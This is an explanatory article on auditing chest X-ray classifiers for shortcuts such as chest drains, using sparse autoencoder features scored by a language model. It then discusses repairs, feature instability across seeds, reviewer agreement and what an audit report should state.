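In one published experiment, Fel and colleagues carried out most of the steps of an audit and then repaired the model. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on radiographs in which the presence of a chest drain predicted the label. They then used a language model to pick out the suspicious features, and retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them.

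### Training data that can't separate the drain from the disease

The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, took 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, each from a different patient. Half showed a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. A classifier can therefore fit these data equally well by detecting drains or by detecting pneumothorax.

The validation and test sets each have 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across these four groups. A classifier that looked only for drains would be wrong about every patient who has a drain or a pneumothorax but not both, so it would score 0%.

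The encoder is RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray model that SAE-Rad also used. Fel and colleagues averaged its patch embeddings into 768 numbers per image and trained a linear classifier on them. They kept the encoder frozen, so the repair could change how the classifier uses the embedding but not the embedding itself.

They also trained a top-k SAE on the patch embeddings, with 12,288 features, 64 of them active at a time. To shorten the list, they took each feature's highest activation in each training image and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a pneumothorax from images without. This step can't separate drain features from pneumothorax features, because a perfect feature of either kind would get the same score on these images.

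### Scoring features with a language model

Claude Opus 5.5 scored the 120 features, one per request. Each request contained a row of the five training radiographs on which the feature was most active, with an overlay marking where it was active. The requests didn't include drain labels, activation statistics or whether the feature was more common in sick or healthy patients. The model returned a short description, a category, a confidence level and a score from 0 to 10. One of the categories was "incoherent", so the model didn't have to assign a meaning to every feature.

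Fel and colleagues used two prompts. In the tube prompt, they told the model that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. They kept the 24 features that the model put in the drain or tube category with a score of at least 8. In the other prompt, they didn't mention drains and asked whether the feature marked something that isn't evidence of pneumothorax but could correlate with it in a particular dataset. With this prompt, 38 features scored at least 8, including 18 of the 24 from the tube prompt.

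Feature 216, which the model described as an oblique chest drain crossing the lung, scored 10 with the tube prompt and 9 with the general one. The general prompt also caught things that a search for tubes would miss:

| Feature | What the model described | Why it might go along with pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 6653 | ECG leads near the shoulders and upper chest | Staff monitor the heartbeat of sicker patients |
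| 8510 | Top border with side markers and text such as "portable" | Portable machines are for patients who can't easily be moved |
| 5665 | Bottom border or the edge of a black padding strip | Image shape can differ between machines or hospitals |

The right-hand column lists hypotheses that an auditor could test with labels for each item. Some independent evidence suggests that chest X-ray models pick up such marks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which patches it combines information from. On 79% of 200 radiographs from NIH-CXR14, one head attended far more to the image corners, where annotations usually are, than to the lungs (about 35 times as much on average). Two other transformers had similar heads. Attention alone doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on the marks, but Jiménez-Sánchez and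 colleagues mention preliminary results in mammography in which a classifier did worse without the text that names the view.

The main weakness of the scoring is the choice of images. If the five radiographs came from the confounded training set, as the description suggests, then every image with a pneumothorax also had a drain. The images for a true pneumothorax feature would therefore all show drains, and the model could recognise the feature only from the position of the overlay, which often fits a drain just as well. Adding images of patients with only a pneumothorax or only a drain would have made correct scoring much easier.

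### From flagged features to a direction

The flagged features served only to sort images. Fel and colleagues then worked out from those images how a drain shifts the embedding:

1. They took 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, none of them in the validation or test sets.
2. They scored each image by its highest activation of each flagged feature, put the features on a common scale and averaged them.
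3. Among the 300 images with a pneumothorax, they kept the 120 highest and 120 lowest scores and dropped the 60 in the middle. They did the same for the 300 without.
4. Within each half, they paired the highest-scoring image with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, which gave 240 pairs.
5. They subtracted the embedding of the low-scoring image in each pair from that of the high-scoring one, and averaged the differences.

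With z⁺ and z⁻ for the two embeddings in a pair, the direction is

v = mean(z⁺ − z⁻) / ‖mean(z⁺ − z⁻)‖

Both images in a pair have the same diagnosis, so the disease should largely cancel out. In the toy model, the embedding is (2, 11) with both a drain and air, and (−4, 3) with the same air but no drain. The difference is (6, 8), which scales to (0.6, 0.8), the drain's direction. The confounded training set only allows a comparison between patients with both and patients with neither. Their difference is (2, 11), which mixes drain and disease, so penalizing it would also penalize the detection of pneumothorax.

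The 600 balanced images are therefore essential, and the researchers needed drain labels to choose them. They also used the drain-labelled validation set to choose the penalty strength and other settings. So the repair as a whole needed drain labels, although the language model worked without them.

A single direction captures only the average effect of a drain, but drains differ in side, course and position. Fel and colleagues therefore added the directions, at right angles to the first, along which the 240 differences varied most. Using eight directions in total worked better than using one. The pairing matters only for these extra directions, because the average difference is the same however the images are paired.

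As a check, they computed the drain direction from the actual labels and measured how much of it lay inside each eight-dimensional subspace. On a scale where 1 means all of it, the tube prompt's subspace scored 0.982 and the general prompt's scored 0.983. Eight random directions out of 768 would score about 0.10. That baseline is easy to beat, since embeddings vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and any eight of the main ones might cover a good part of the drain direction. Even so, the language model's choices evidently sorted the images largely by whether they showed a drain.

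In a test on bird photographs, where the background was the shortcut, penalising the average difference worked better than training a linear probe to detect the shortcut and penalising the probe's direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the average difference and 80% with the probe's direction. A probe tends to give little weight to directions in which images vary a lot for other reasons, even if the shortcut also shifts the embedding along them. Penalising the direction of a probe trained to detect drains would therefore still let the classifier use those directions.

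### The penalty

Fel and colleagues then trained the classifier on the confounded images with an extra term in the loss. In the simplest version, with r for the classifier's weights and λ for the strength of the penalty,

loss = classification loss + λ(r · v)²

The product r · v is how much the score changes when the embedding moves one unit in the drain's direction. For a subspace, the natural extension is to sum the squared products over all eight directions. The researchers also tried other measures of reliance, such as multiplying r · v by how far the image's embedding extends in the drain's direction, or swapping that part of the embedding with another image's. For a linear classifier, these measures are all zero only when r · v is zero.

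Suppose that in the toy model every sick patient has the embedding (2, 11) and every healthy one has (0, 0). The two classifiers, with weights (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), both separate the groups. The first has r · v = 0.8, so its penalty is 0.64λ. The second has r · v = 0, so its penalty is zero. A strong enough penalty therefore favours the second classifier, which detects air.

### How much the repair achieved

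Without a repair, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. Penalties based on the labelled drain direction closed most of this gap, as did older methods that remove the direction from the embedding. Penalties based on the language model's subspaces matched the balanced classifier and in several cases exceeded it. Each result is an average over three training runs.

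These are low scores for a diagnostic test. An accuracy of 56% means 14 correct answers out of 25. Guessing would score about 40% on this measure, because the worst of four small groups usually falls below 50% by chance. For the same reason, 56% may understate the balanced classifier's accuracy. If its true accuracy were 66% in all four groups, the worst group would still score about 56% on average. Either way, the repair improved the classifier, but it is still weak.

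The test set is also too small to rank the methods. At 56%, the standard error with 25 patients is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. Averaging three training runs doesn't reduce this much, because the patients are the same each time. One patient is worth 4 points, so a method that beats balanced training by a few points may have classified one more patient correctly. Even the improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% would be only about 1.7 standard errors if the two results were independent. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 270 patients per group, including 270 with a drain and no pneumothorax, who are hard to find.

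Some of the apparent advantage over labelled drains arises because the labelled version used a single direction, whereas the language model's versions could use up to eight. Fel and colleagues report that eight directions also beat one when they built the pairs from drain labels, so the extra directions probably explain more of the gain than the language model's judgement does. None of the three sources of directions they compared was random, so building pairs from 24 randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement comes from restricting the classifier.

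The drain labels add further uncertainty because a detector produced them. Fel and colleagues cite Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues as their source, but in that study two data-science students without experience in medical imaging labelled the drains by hand. Kina and Petersen later used those labels to train the detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. If Fel and colleagues relied on a similar detector, some test patients may be in the wrong group.

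A detector with better published figures isn't necessarily safer. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports one with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy, but it was tested on images from the collection by Cheplygina and colleagues, which contains only pneumothorax cases. The figures therefore don't show how often it reports a false drain in other patients. The disease labels need checking too, since Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray in PadChest labelled with lung diseases. A radiologist could check the labels on 100 test images in an afternoon.

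The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the drain was a perfect clue to pneumothorax. In hospital data such as Rueckel and colleagues', it is only a partial one. A perfect confounder makes a model most likely to learn the shortcut and makes the shortcut's features most prominent. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. The general prompt didn't mention drains, but it gave medical devices as its leading example of a spurious cue.

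In both prompts, the researchers told the language model that it was auditing features for a study of shortcut learning, which may have encouraged it to find shortcuts. To measure this effect, they could run the same prompts on randomly chosen features and count how many score at least 8. They report no check by a radiologist in the appendix on scoring. Stratifying the 600 balanced images would have been an easy partial check, because it would show directly whether each flagged feature tracks drains.

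The test doesn't show whether catching the ECG leads, text and borders helped, because the test groups are balanced for drains only and the two prompts led to similar results. Finding out would require a test set balanced for those cues as well.

### Choosing a repair

Once an auditor flags a feature, the most direct alternative to a penalty is to collect balanced data, so that the confounder no longer predicts the disease. *MIMM-X* (2025) supports this with an experiment on CheXpert, in which the researchers linked sex and age to pleural effusion in the training data, then reversed the link in the test data. Most repair methods fell to about 50% accuracy. Only balancing the data and the paper's own method, which separates the signals for disease, sex and age inside the model, still worked well. After the other repairs, a classifier could still predict sex or age with more than 60% accuracy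 from the part of the model meant for the disease.

Balancing the groups by discarding images can remove most of the data. Only about 170 of Rueckel and colleagues' 2,979 patients had a pneumothorax without a drain, so a set with equal numbers in all four groups would have about 680 patients, less than a quarter of the total. An auditor can instead freeze the encoder and retrain only the final classifier on a small balanced set, but this isn't always enough. When Kina and Petersen tried it on two medical models, it helped little or not at all.

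Removing the feature is quicker, since it needs no new patients. There is little evidence from medicine, and masking scanner features in prostate slides changed the results only slightly. A better-known success comes from language models, where a method called SHIFT removes features that people judge irrelevant. Researchers tested it on a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies but had learned to use gender. According to *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, removing 55 features gave a worst-group accuracy of 76%, and removing only the 10 at the model's input gave 72.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from features close to individual words. If a medical shortcut is as simple as a word printed in the corner, covering the word in every image may work as well as removing features, and it is easier to check.

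For a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, removing a direction and strongly penalising reliance on it are nearly equivalent, and both worked about equally well in the CheXpert experiment. Unlike removal, a penalty leaves the embedding intact, which is useful if another program needs to find drains, for example to check their placement. But it requires retraining the classifier, which a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't do.

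Kina and Petersen propose a repair that changes only the final scores. A classifier trained on confounded data learns that pneumothorax is common among patients with drains and rare among the rest, and it builds this into every score. They recalibrate each group separately, as if half its patients had the disease. With π for the share of a group's training patients who have a pneumothorax, the basic adjustment is

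new odds = old odds × (1 − π) / π

Suppose π is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. A drained patient with a score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. The adjustment lowers the odds to 0.5, which gives a new score of 0.33. An undrained patient's score rises from 0.4 to 0.67, so the undrained patient now ranks above the drained one.

Kina and Petersen measured AUROC on two comparisons. In the first, all the images with pneumothorax showed a drain and none of the images without it did, so the drain was a correct clue. The second reversed this, so the drain was misleading.

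| Model | Recalibrated | Drain is a correct clue | Drain is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | No | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet, fully trained | Yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | No | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | Yes | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | No | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | Yes | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The result for DenseNet, a standard image network, is impressive for such a small change. The correction seems to have gone too far in the two frozen models, which now do better when the drain is misleading. Each comparison has only 25 patients on each side, so this could partly be chance.

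Recalibration has limits that the table doesn't show. It needs the drain status of every new patient, so a hospital would have to run a drain detector alongside the classifier. It also needs some patients who break the pattern. In training data like Fel and colleagues', π is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, so there is nothing to calibrate. Finally, recalibration normally keeps the order of patients within each group, so for undrained patients it amounts to lowering the alarm threshold and can't make the model better at distinguishing those who have a pneumothorax from those who don't.

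If none of these repairs is possible, a hospital can still restrict how it uses the model. It could run the model only on patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis. It would have to measure accuracy and set the threshold on those patients alone, since the overall figures would be too optimistic. A drain feature can help by flagging images whose scores the hospital should ignore. Restriction makes most sense for a confounder that staff can easily recognise, since it would be hard to apply to a scanner effect that nobody can see.

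### Auditing again after the repair

A repair can leave a shortcut in place but make it undetectable by the test that found it. If training changes the encoder as well as the classifier, the encoder may come to represent drains along a new direction that neither the penalty nor the original probe covers. The signal may also move into a form that linear probes can't detect but later layers can still use. Fel and colleagues saw both happen with the bird photographs. After one method removed the background signal from a middle layer, a newly trained linear probe could barely detect it, but a small neural network still could, with an AUROC above 0.98. Linear probes could detect it again within two layers.

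An auditor therefore has to train new linear and nonlinear probes on the repaired model, and repeat this at later layers, because rerunning the old probe isn't enough. A low penalty isn't evidence of success, because training reduced it directly. Recomputing the penalised direction during training can help the penalty follow the signal, but in a small artificial network, very frequent updates drove the signal into a nonlinear form.

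The meaning of a new probe's result depends on the repair. The CheXpert experiment froze the encoder, so drains are exactly as detectable from the embedding as before, and detecting them there doesn't mean the repair failed. The auditor has to test whether the classifier's score still changes with the drain, for example by editing drains out of radiographs. If the repair was meant to erase the drain signal, a probe that still detects it shows that the erasure was incomplete.

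The new audit also has to cover the other confounders on the list. A classifier that can no longer use drains is still trained on the same confounded data, and ECG leads or the word "portable" may be the next easiest clue. The tube prompt's repair did not stop the classifier from using these. This final test should use new patients, because testing a repair on the same patients used to select it tends to overestimate how well it works.

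## What an audit can miss

An auditor can carry out every step correctly and still miss a confounder. It may not be on anyone's list of possible confounders, the SAE may have no feature for it, or the reviewers may see it without recognising it.

### Confounders that nobody listed

Before SAEs reached medical imaging, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether older kinds of explanation could expose a confounder that the user didn't know about. The researchers used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the images of a single class. In the hand radiographs, the tag marked children who hadn't reached puberty. The researchers counted a model as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images moved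 more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared heat maps, using a similarity score on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in hand radiographs:

| Comparison | Guided Backprop | Three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Relying model, tagged image: heat map against a map of the tag alone | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
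| Untagged image: relying model against clean model | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Clean model, tagged image: heat map against a map of the tag alone | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |

The heat maps marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also partly marked it when the model ignored it. The middle row imitates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert such an auditor. By their own scale, three of the four methods gave the two models rather different maps, but a real auditor has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand wouldn't lead them to suspect a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) similarly replies that explanations often contain a lot of information about a model's dependence on planted signals, but that people often can't see it.

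Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a planted signal was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3 among people who hadn't heard that there might be planted signals. It fell to 2 only when people had heard this and the explanation measured how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. The explanations made people more cautious, but most people still didn't reject the model.

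In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested six explanation methods on CheXpert radiographs, with an enlarged heart as the disease. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images, in both the training and the test data. The AUROC rose with the share of diseased images that had the artifact and almost reached 1 at 100%, so ranking the models by an ordinary test would have put the most confounded one first.

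They scored each method by how much of the planted signal fell within the 10% of pixels it marked most strongly. The best were SHAP, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes, and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to explain itself. SHAP scored very well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the model used the signal. These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but the scoring relied on knowing where the signal was, so they don't show that a reader who had never heard of the tag would notice it. In *Attri-Net* (2024), the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was clearly legible in the model's summary image for an enlarged heart. A reader could hardly miss it, but few confounders are readable text.

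SAE features might do better, because a reviewer can go through them without having a particular confounder in mind. *BlueGlass* (2025) gives an example from an object detector. One unit responded to hands, and the model sometimes predicted a knife or a phone near a hand when the object was missing or unclear. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search in a classifier of everyday images. It looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely accompany that class in unbiased images, and it found examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. This method needs unbiased images, which auditors of medical models usually lack.

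The nearest medical equivalent is the CheXpert audit by Fel and colleagues. But its general prompt listed hardware, borders, text and markers as things to look for, so the confounders it found weren't really unknown. A better test would copy the design of Adebayo and colleagues. Researchers would plant a signal in the training data of some models and leave others clean, then give the SAE features to auditors who don't know what the signal is or which models are clean. The researchers would count false alarms as well as discoveries.

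### Features that change with the random seed

A seed sets the random numbers from which an SAE's training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on language models, changing only the seed, and compared their features. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Overlap was lower for larger SAEs and for SAEs that use the top-k rule, as many medical ones do.

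Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, that share would be only 0.58⁸, or about 1%. So some features appear in nearly every run and others in almost none, and a few extra runs won't find all of the rare ones. A good description isn't enough to identify a feature as common, because many of the unshared features had one too.

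Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable, because their SAEs were smaller and they matched only the decoder directions. More usefully, they found that unstable features matter less, since removing many of them damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features from different seeds also covered much the same subspace, so the SAEs seem to divide up the same information in different ways.

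Unstable features, which don't recur reliably across training runs, could still matter to an audit. They were active on 0.18% of the text on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for an unusual device would also rarely be active. Gerasimov and colleagues build more stable sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by pooling several runs and keeping the features that recur most, which could discard the ones an auditor needs.

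*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* covers two general-purpose image encoders, with five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in each of three settings. Removing a feature and removing its match from another SAE had nearly the same effect on the output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. In the worst setting, 88% of single-feature ablations would therefore not have carried over. No pair agreed this closely when the second SAE had random directions or the matches were shuffled, so the agreement isn't due to chance. The only medical figure is from outside imaging. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), 21% of the features recurred across three seeds, and the paper warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

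An auditor should train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and report how many of them contain each flagged feature. Because an SAE can split one finding across many features, it makes sense to compare what whole groups of drain features do, as well as to look for one-to-one matches.

### Plausible features from random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted activations. In the larger models, the randomised copies scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

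Features from randomised copies mostly responded to a single word, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from a trained model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They report that their baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. However, the baseline that came closest was far from random, because its decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. Each could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, so training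 clearly helped, though perhaps less than one would expect.

Medical imaging has one good example of this control, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. Besides classification, the researchers measured how consistently a feature's top images showed the same few organs:

| Model | Consistency score over 32 SAE settings |
|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.356–0.714 |
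| BiomedParse | 0.036–0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038–0.202 |

Only DINOv3 beat the random baseline in every setting. The researchers left the random copy out of their description test because its features lacked meaning, but Heap and colleagues question this kind of test. Including the random copy would show how often MedGemma picks the right description for a random model's features.

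A feature that also appears in an untrained model can still matter in an audit for confounders. For example, a black border is already in the pixels, so an untrained model can pass it on. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one shows only whether training was needed to produce the feature.

### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the CT and MRI study, the SAEs left 6% to 11% of the variance unexplained for BiomedParse and 16% to 35% for DINOv3. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.54%, for an SAE applied to one layer of MedGemma.

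Even 0.54% is enough to hide a confounder. If a site marker appears in 1% of images and accounts for 20% of the variance in those images, it accounts for about 0.2% of the variance overall. An SAE could fail to capture the marker entirely with hardly any effect on the total variance explained.

Korznikov and colleagues show that SAEs miss rare signals. They mixed 3,200 known signals, some common and some rare, into artificial activations of 100 numbers each. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the signals, and nearly all the signals they recovered were common ones. The fourth type, top-k, recovered 43%. The CT and MRI study combined two of the three weaker types, so its SAEs may well have missed rare findings too.

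A bigger SAE may not solve this. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that larger SAEs for language models had trouble reconstructing mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A linear model could also predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activation, so the error isn't just noise.

The part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct can also make an ablation misleading. The usual procedure adds this part back after removing a feature, so any drain signal in it survives even if the auditor removes every drain feature. If the confounder is labelled, the auditor can check for this by training one probe on the original embedding, one on the SAE's reconstruction and one on the difference between them. If the three probes detected drains with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.90, the SAE would have lost most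 of the drain signal, and an audit of its features couldn't show that the classifier ignores drains.

### What reviewers can't see

A clinician who sees the name "pleural effusion" above five radiographs with fluid will probably agree with it, whatever the feature responds to. Hiding the name helps, but reviewers then have to agree with each other. Han and colleagues measured agreement about confounders with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

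kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each decide that 10 of 100 features respond to a device, and they have 5 of these in common. They agree on 90% of the features, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 15 features that at least one reader picked, only 5 were picked by both. The auditor should test all 15.

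Adding more reviewers won't help an audit catch signals that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. No reviewer could identify a feature that tracks such a signal by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

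Rare confounders are a matter of numbers. If a confounder appears in a share f of images, the number of randomly chosen images that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or about 3 / f when f is small

| Share of images with the confounder | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With five images per feature, as in the CheXpert audit, a reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing a confounder at least once only if it appears in at least about 45% of the images that activate the feature. With ten images, the figure is 26%. These percentages are rough guides because top-activating images aren't a random sample. Several images of the same patient also provide little more information than one.

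Showing that a confounder is associated with the disease takes more images than spotting it. With p₁ and p₂ for its frequency in sick and healthy patients, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The metal triangles in mammograms appeared in about 8% of images with a finding and 1% of normal ones. Detecting this difference would take about 134 patients per group. If the frequencies were 2% and 1%, it would take about 2,300 per group.

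### Testing the outputs instead

Given these problems, auditors may not need to look inside the model at all. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by reviewing errors and splitting the test set. A hospital wants to know whether the model misses untreated patients, and a subgroup test measures that directly. The test doesn't depend on seeds or feature names, and it works on commercial products whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Testing in other hospitals can also reveal an unidentified confounder if accuracy drops there. *Position* (2025) argues in favour of SAEs but accepts that they may be less effective than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to act on.

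It defends SAEs as good at finding concepts that nobody has specified, and gives auditing and health as examples. Output tests can miss such concepts. As the planted tags showed, a test set with the same confounder as the training data makes a bad model look excellent. Another hospital's images may also share the confounder, as happened with the COVID-19 models. And someone has to think of a subgroup before anyone can label it. Cooke and colleagues note the same limitation in methods that search a model's activations for a shortcut, because the user has to name the shortcut first.

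SAE features have suggested subgroups that few people would have listed, such as patients with piercings, inverted radiographs and images with "portable" printed at the top. An auditor can label a few hundred such images and run an ordinary subgroup test. If the model does equally well with and without the printed word, the word becomes much less worrying as a possible confounder.

Reading a network's mistakes can also suggest subgroups to test, and none of the studies discussed here compares this approach with examining features. A simple comparison would give one team the misclassified images and another the features, allow both the same number of hours, and count how many of the subgroups each team suggests matter. An auditor with time for only one kind of test should test the outputs, on known subgroups and in another hospital. Examining features is worth the extra work when there is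 time to follow up what they suggest.

### What an audit report should state

To judge a feature audit, readers need to know which features the auditor named, how the auditor found them, and what the auditor didn't check. The entries below are for an invented audit of a pneumothorax classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Version 2.1; patch embeddings from the last layer, which the classifier uses |
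| SAE settings | Top-k with k = 64; 12,288 units, of which 900 were never active; 8% of variance not rebuilt |
| Seeds | Five; the main drain feature had a match in four |
| Vocabulary | 400 findings, 60 device and acquisition terms, 50 decoys; minimum similarity 0.25 |
| Features left unnamed | 71% of active units |
| Confounders tested | Drains (hand labels), projection and scanner (file header), age (patient record) |
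| Confounders not tested | ECG leads and printed text (no labels); body build (not recorded) |
| Controls | Untrained copy of the model, shuffled names, 99 random groups of features |
| Sample sizes | Patients in each combination of disease and confounder; the smallest group had 140 |
| Human review | Two radiologists who didn't see the names; kappa 0.61 |

An audit can reasonably leave a large share of features unnamed. In GeoSAE, 122 of 161 features had no specific association, and forcing names on them would have been worse. But the auditor should report how much the unnamed features matter to the diagnosis, which can be tested by removing them all at once, with random groups as a control. If the unnamed features account for most of the model's performance, the audit has explained little of how the model reaches its answer, even if the names given to the other features are good.

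Before using a model, a hospital needs to know which confounders the audit did not test, so the report should list them. If the hospital's bedside machines print "portable" on every image and the report lists printed text as untested, the hospital can first test whether the text affects the model on its own patients' images.
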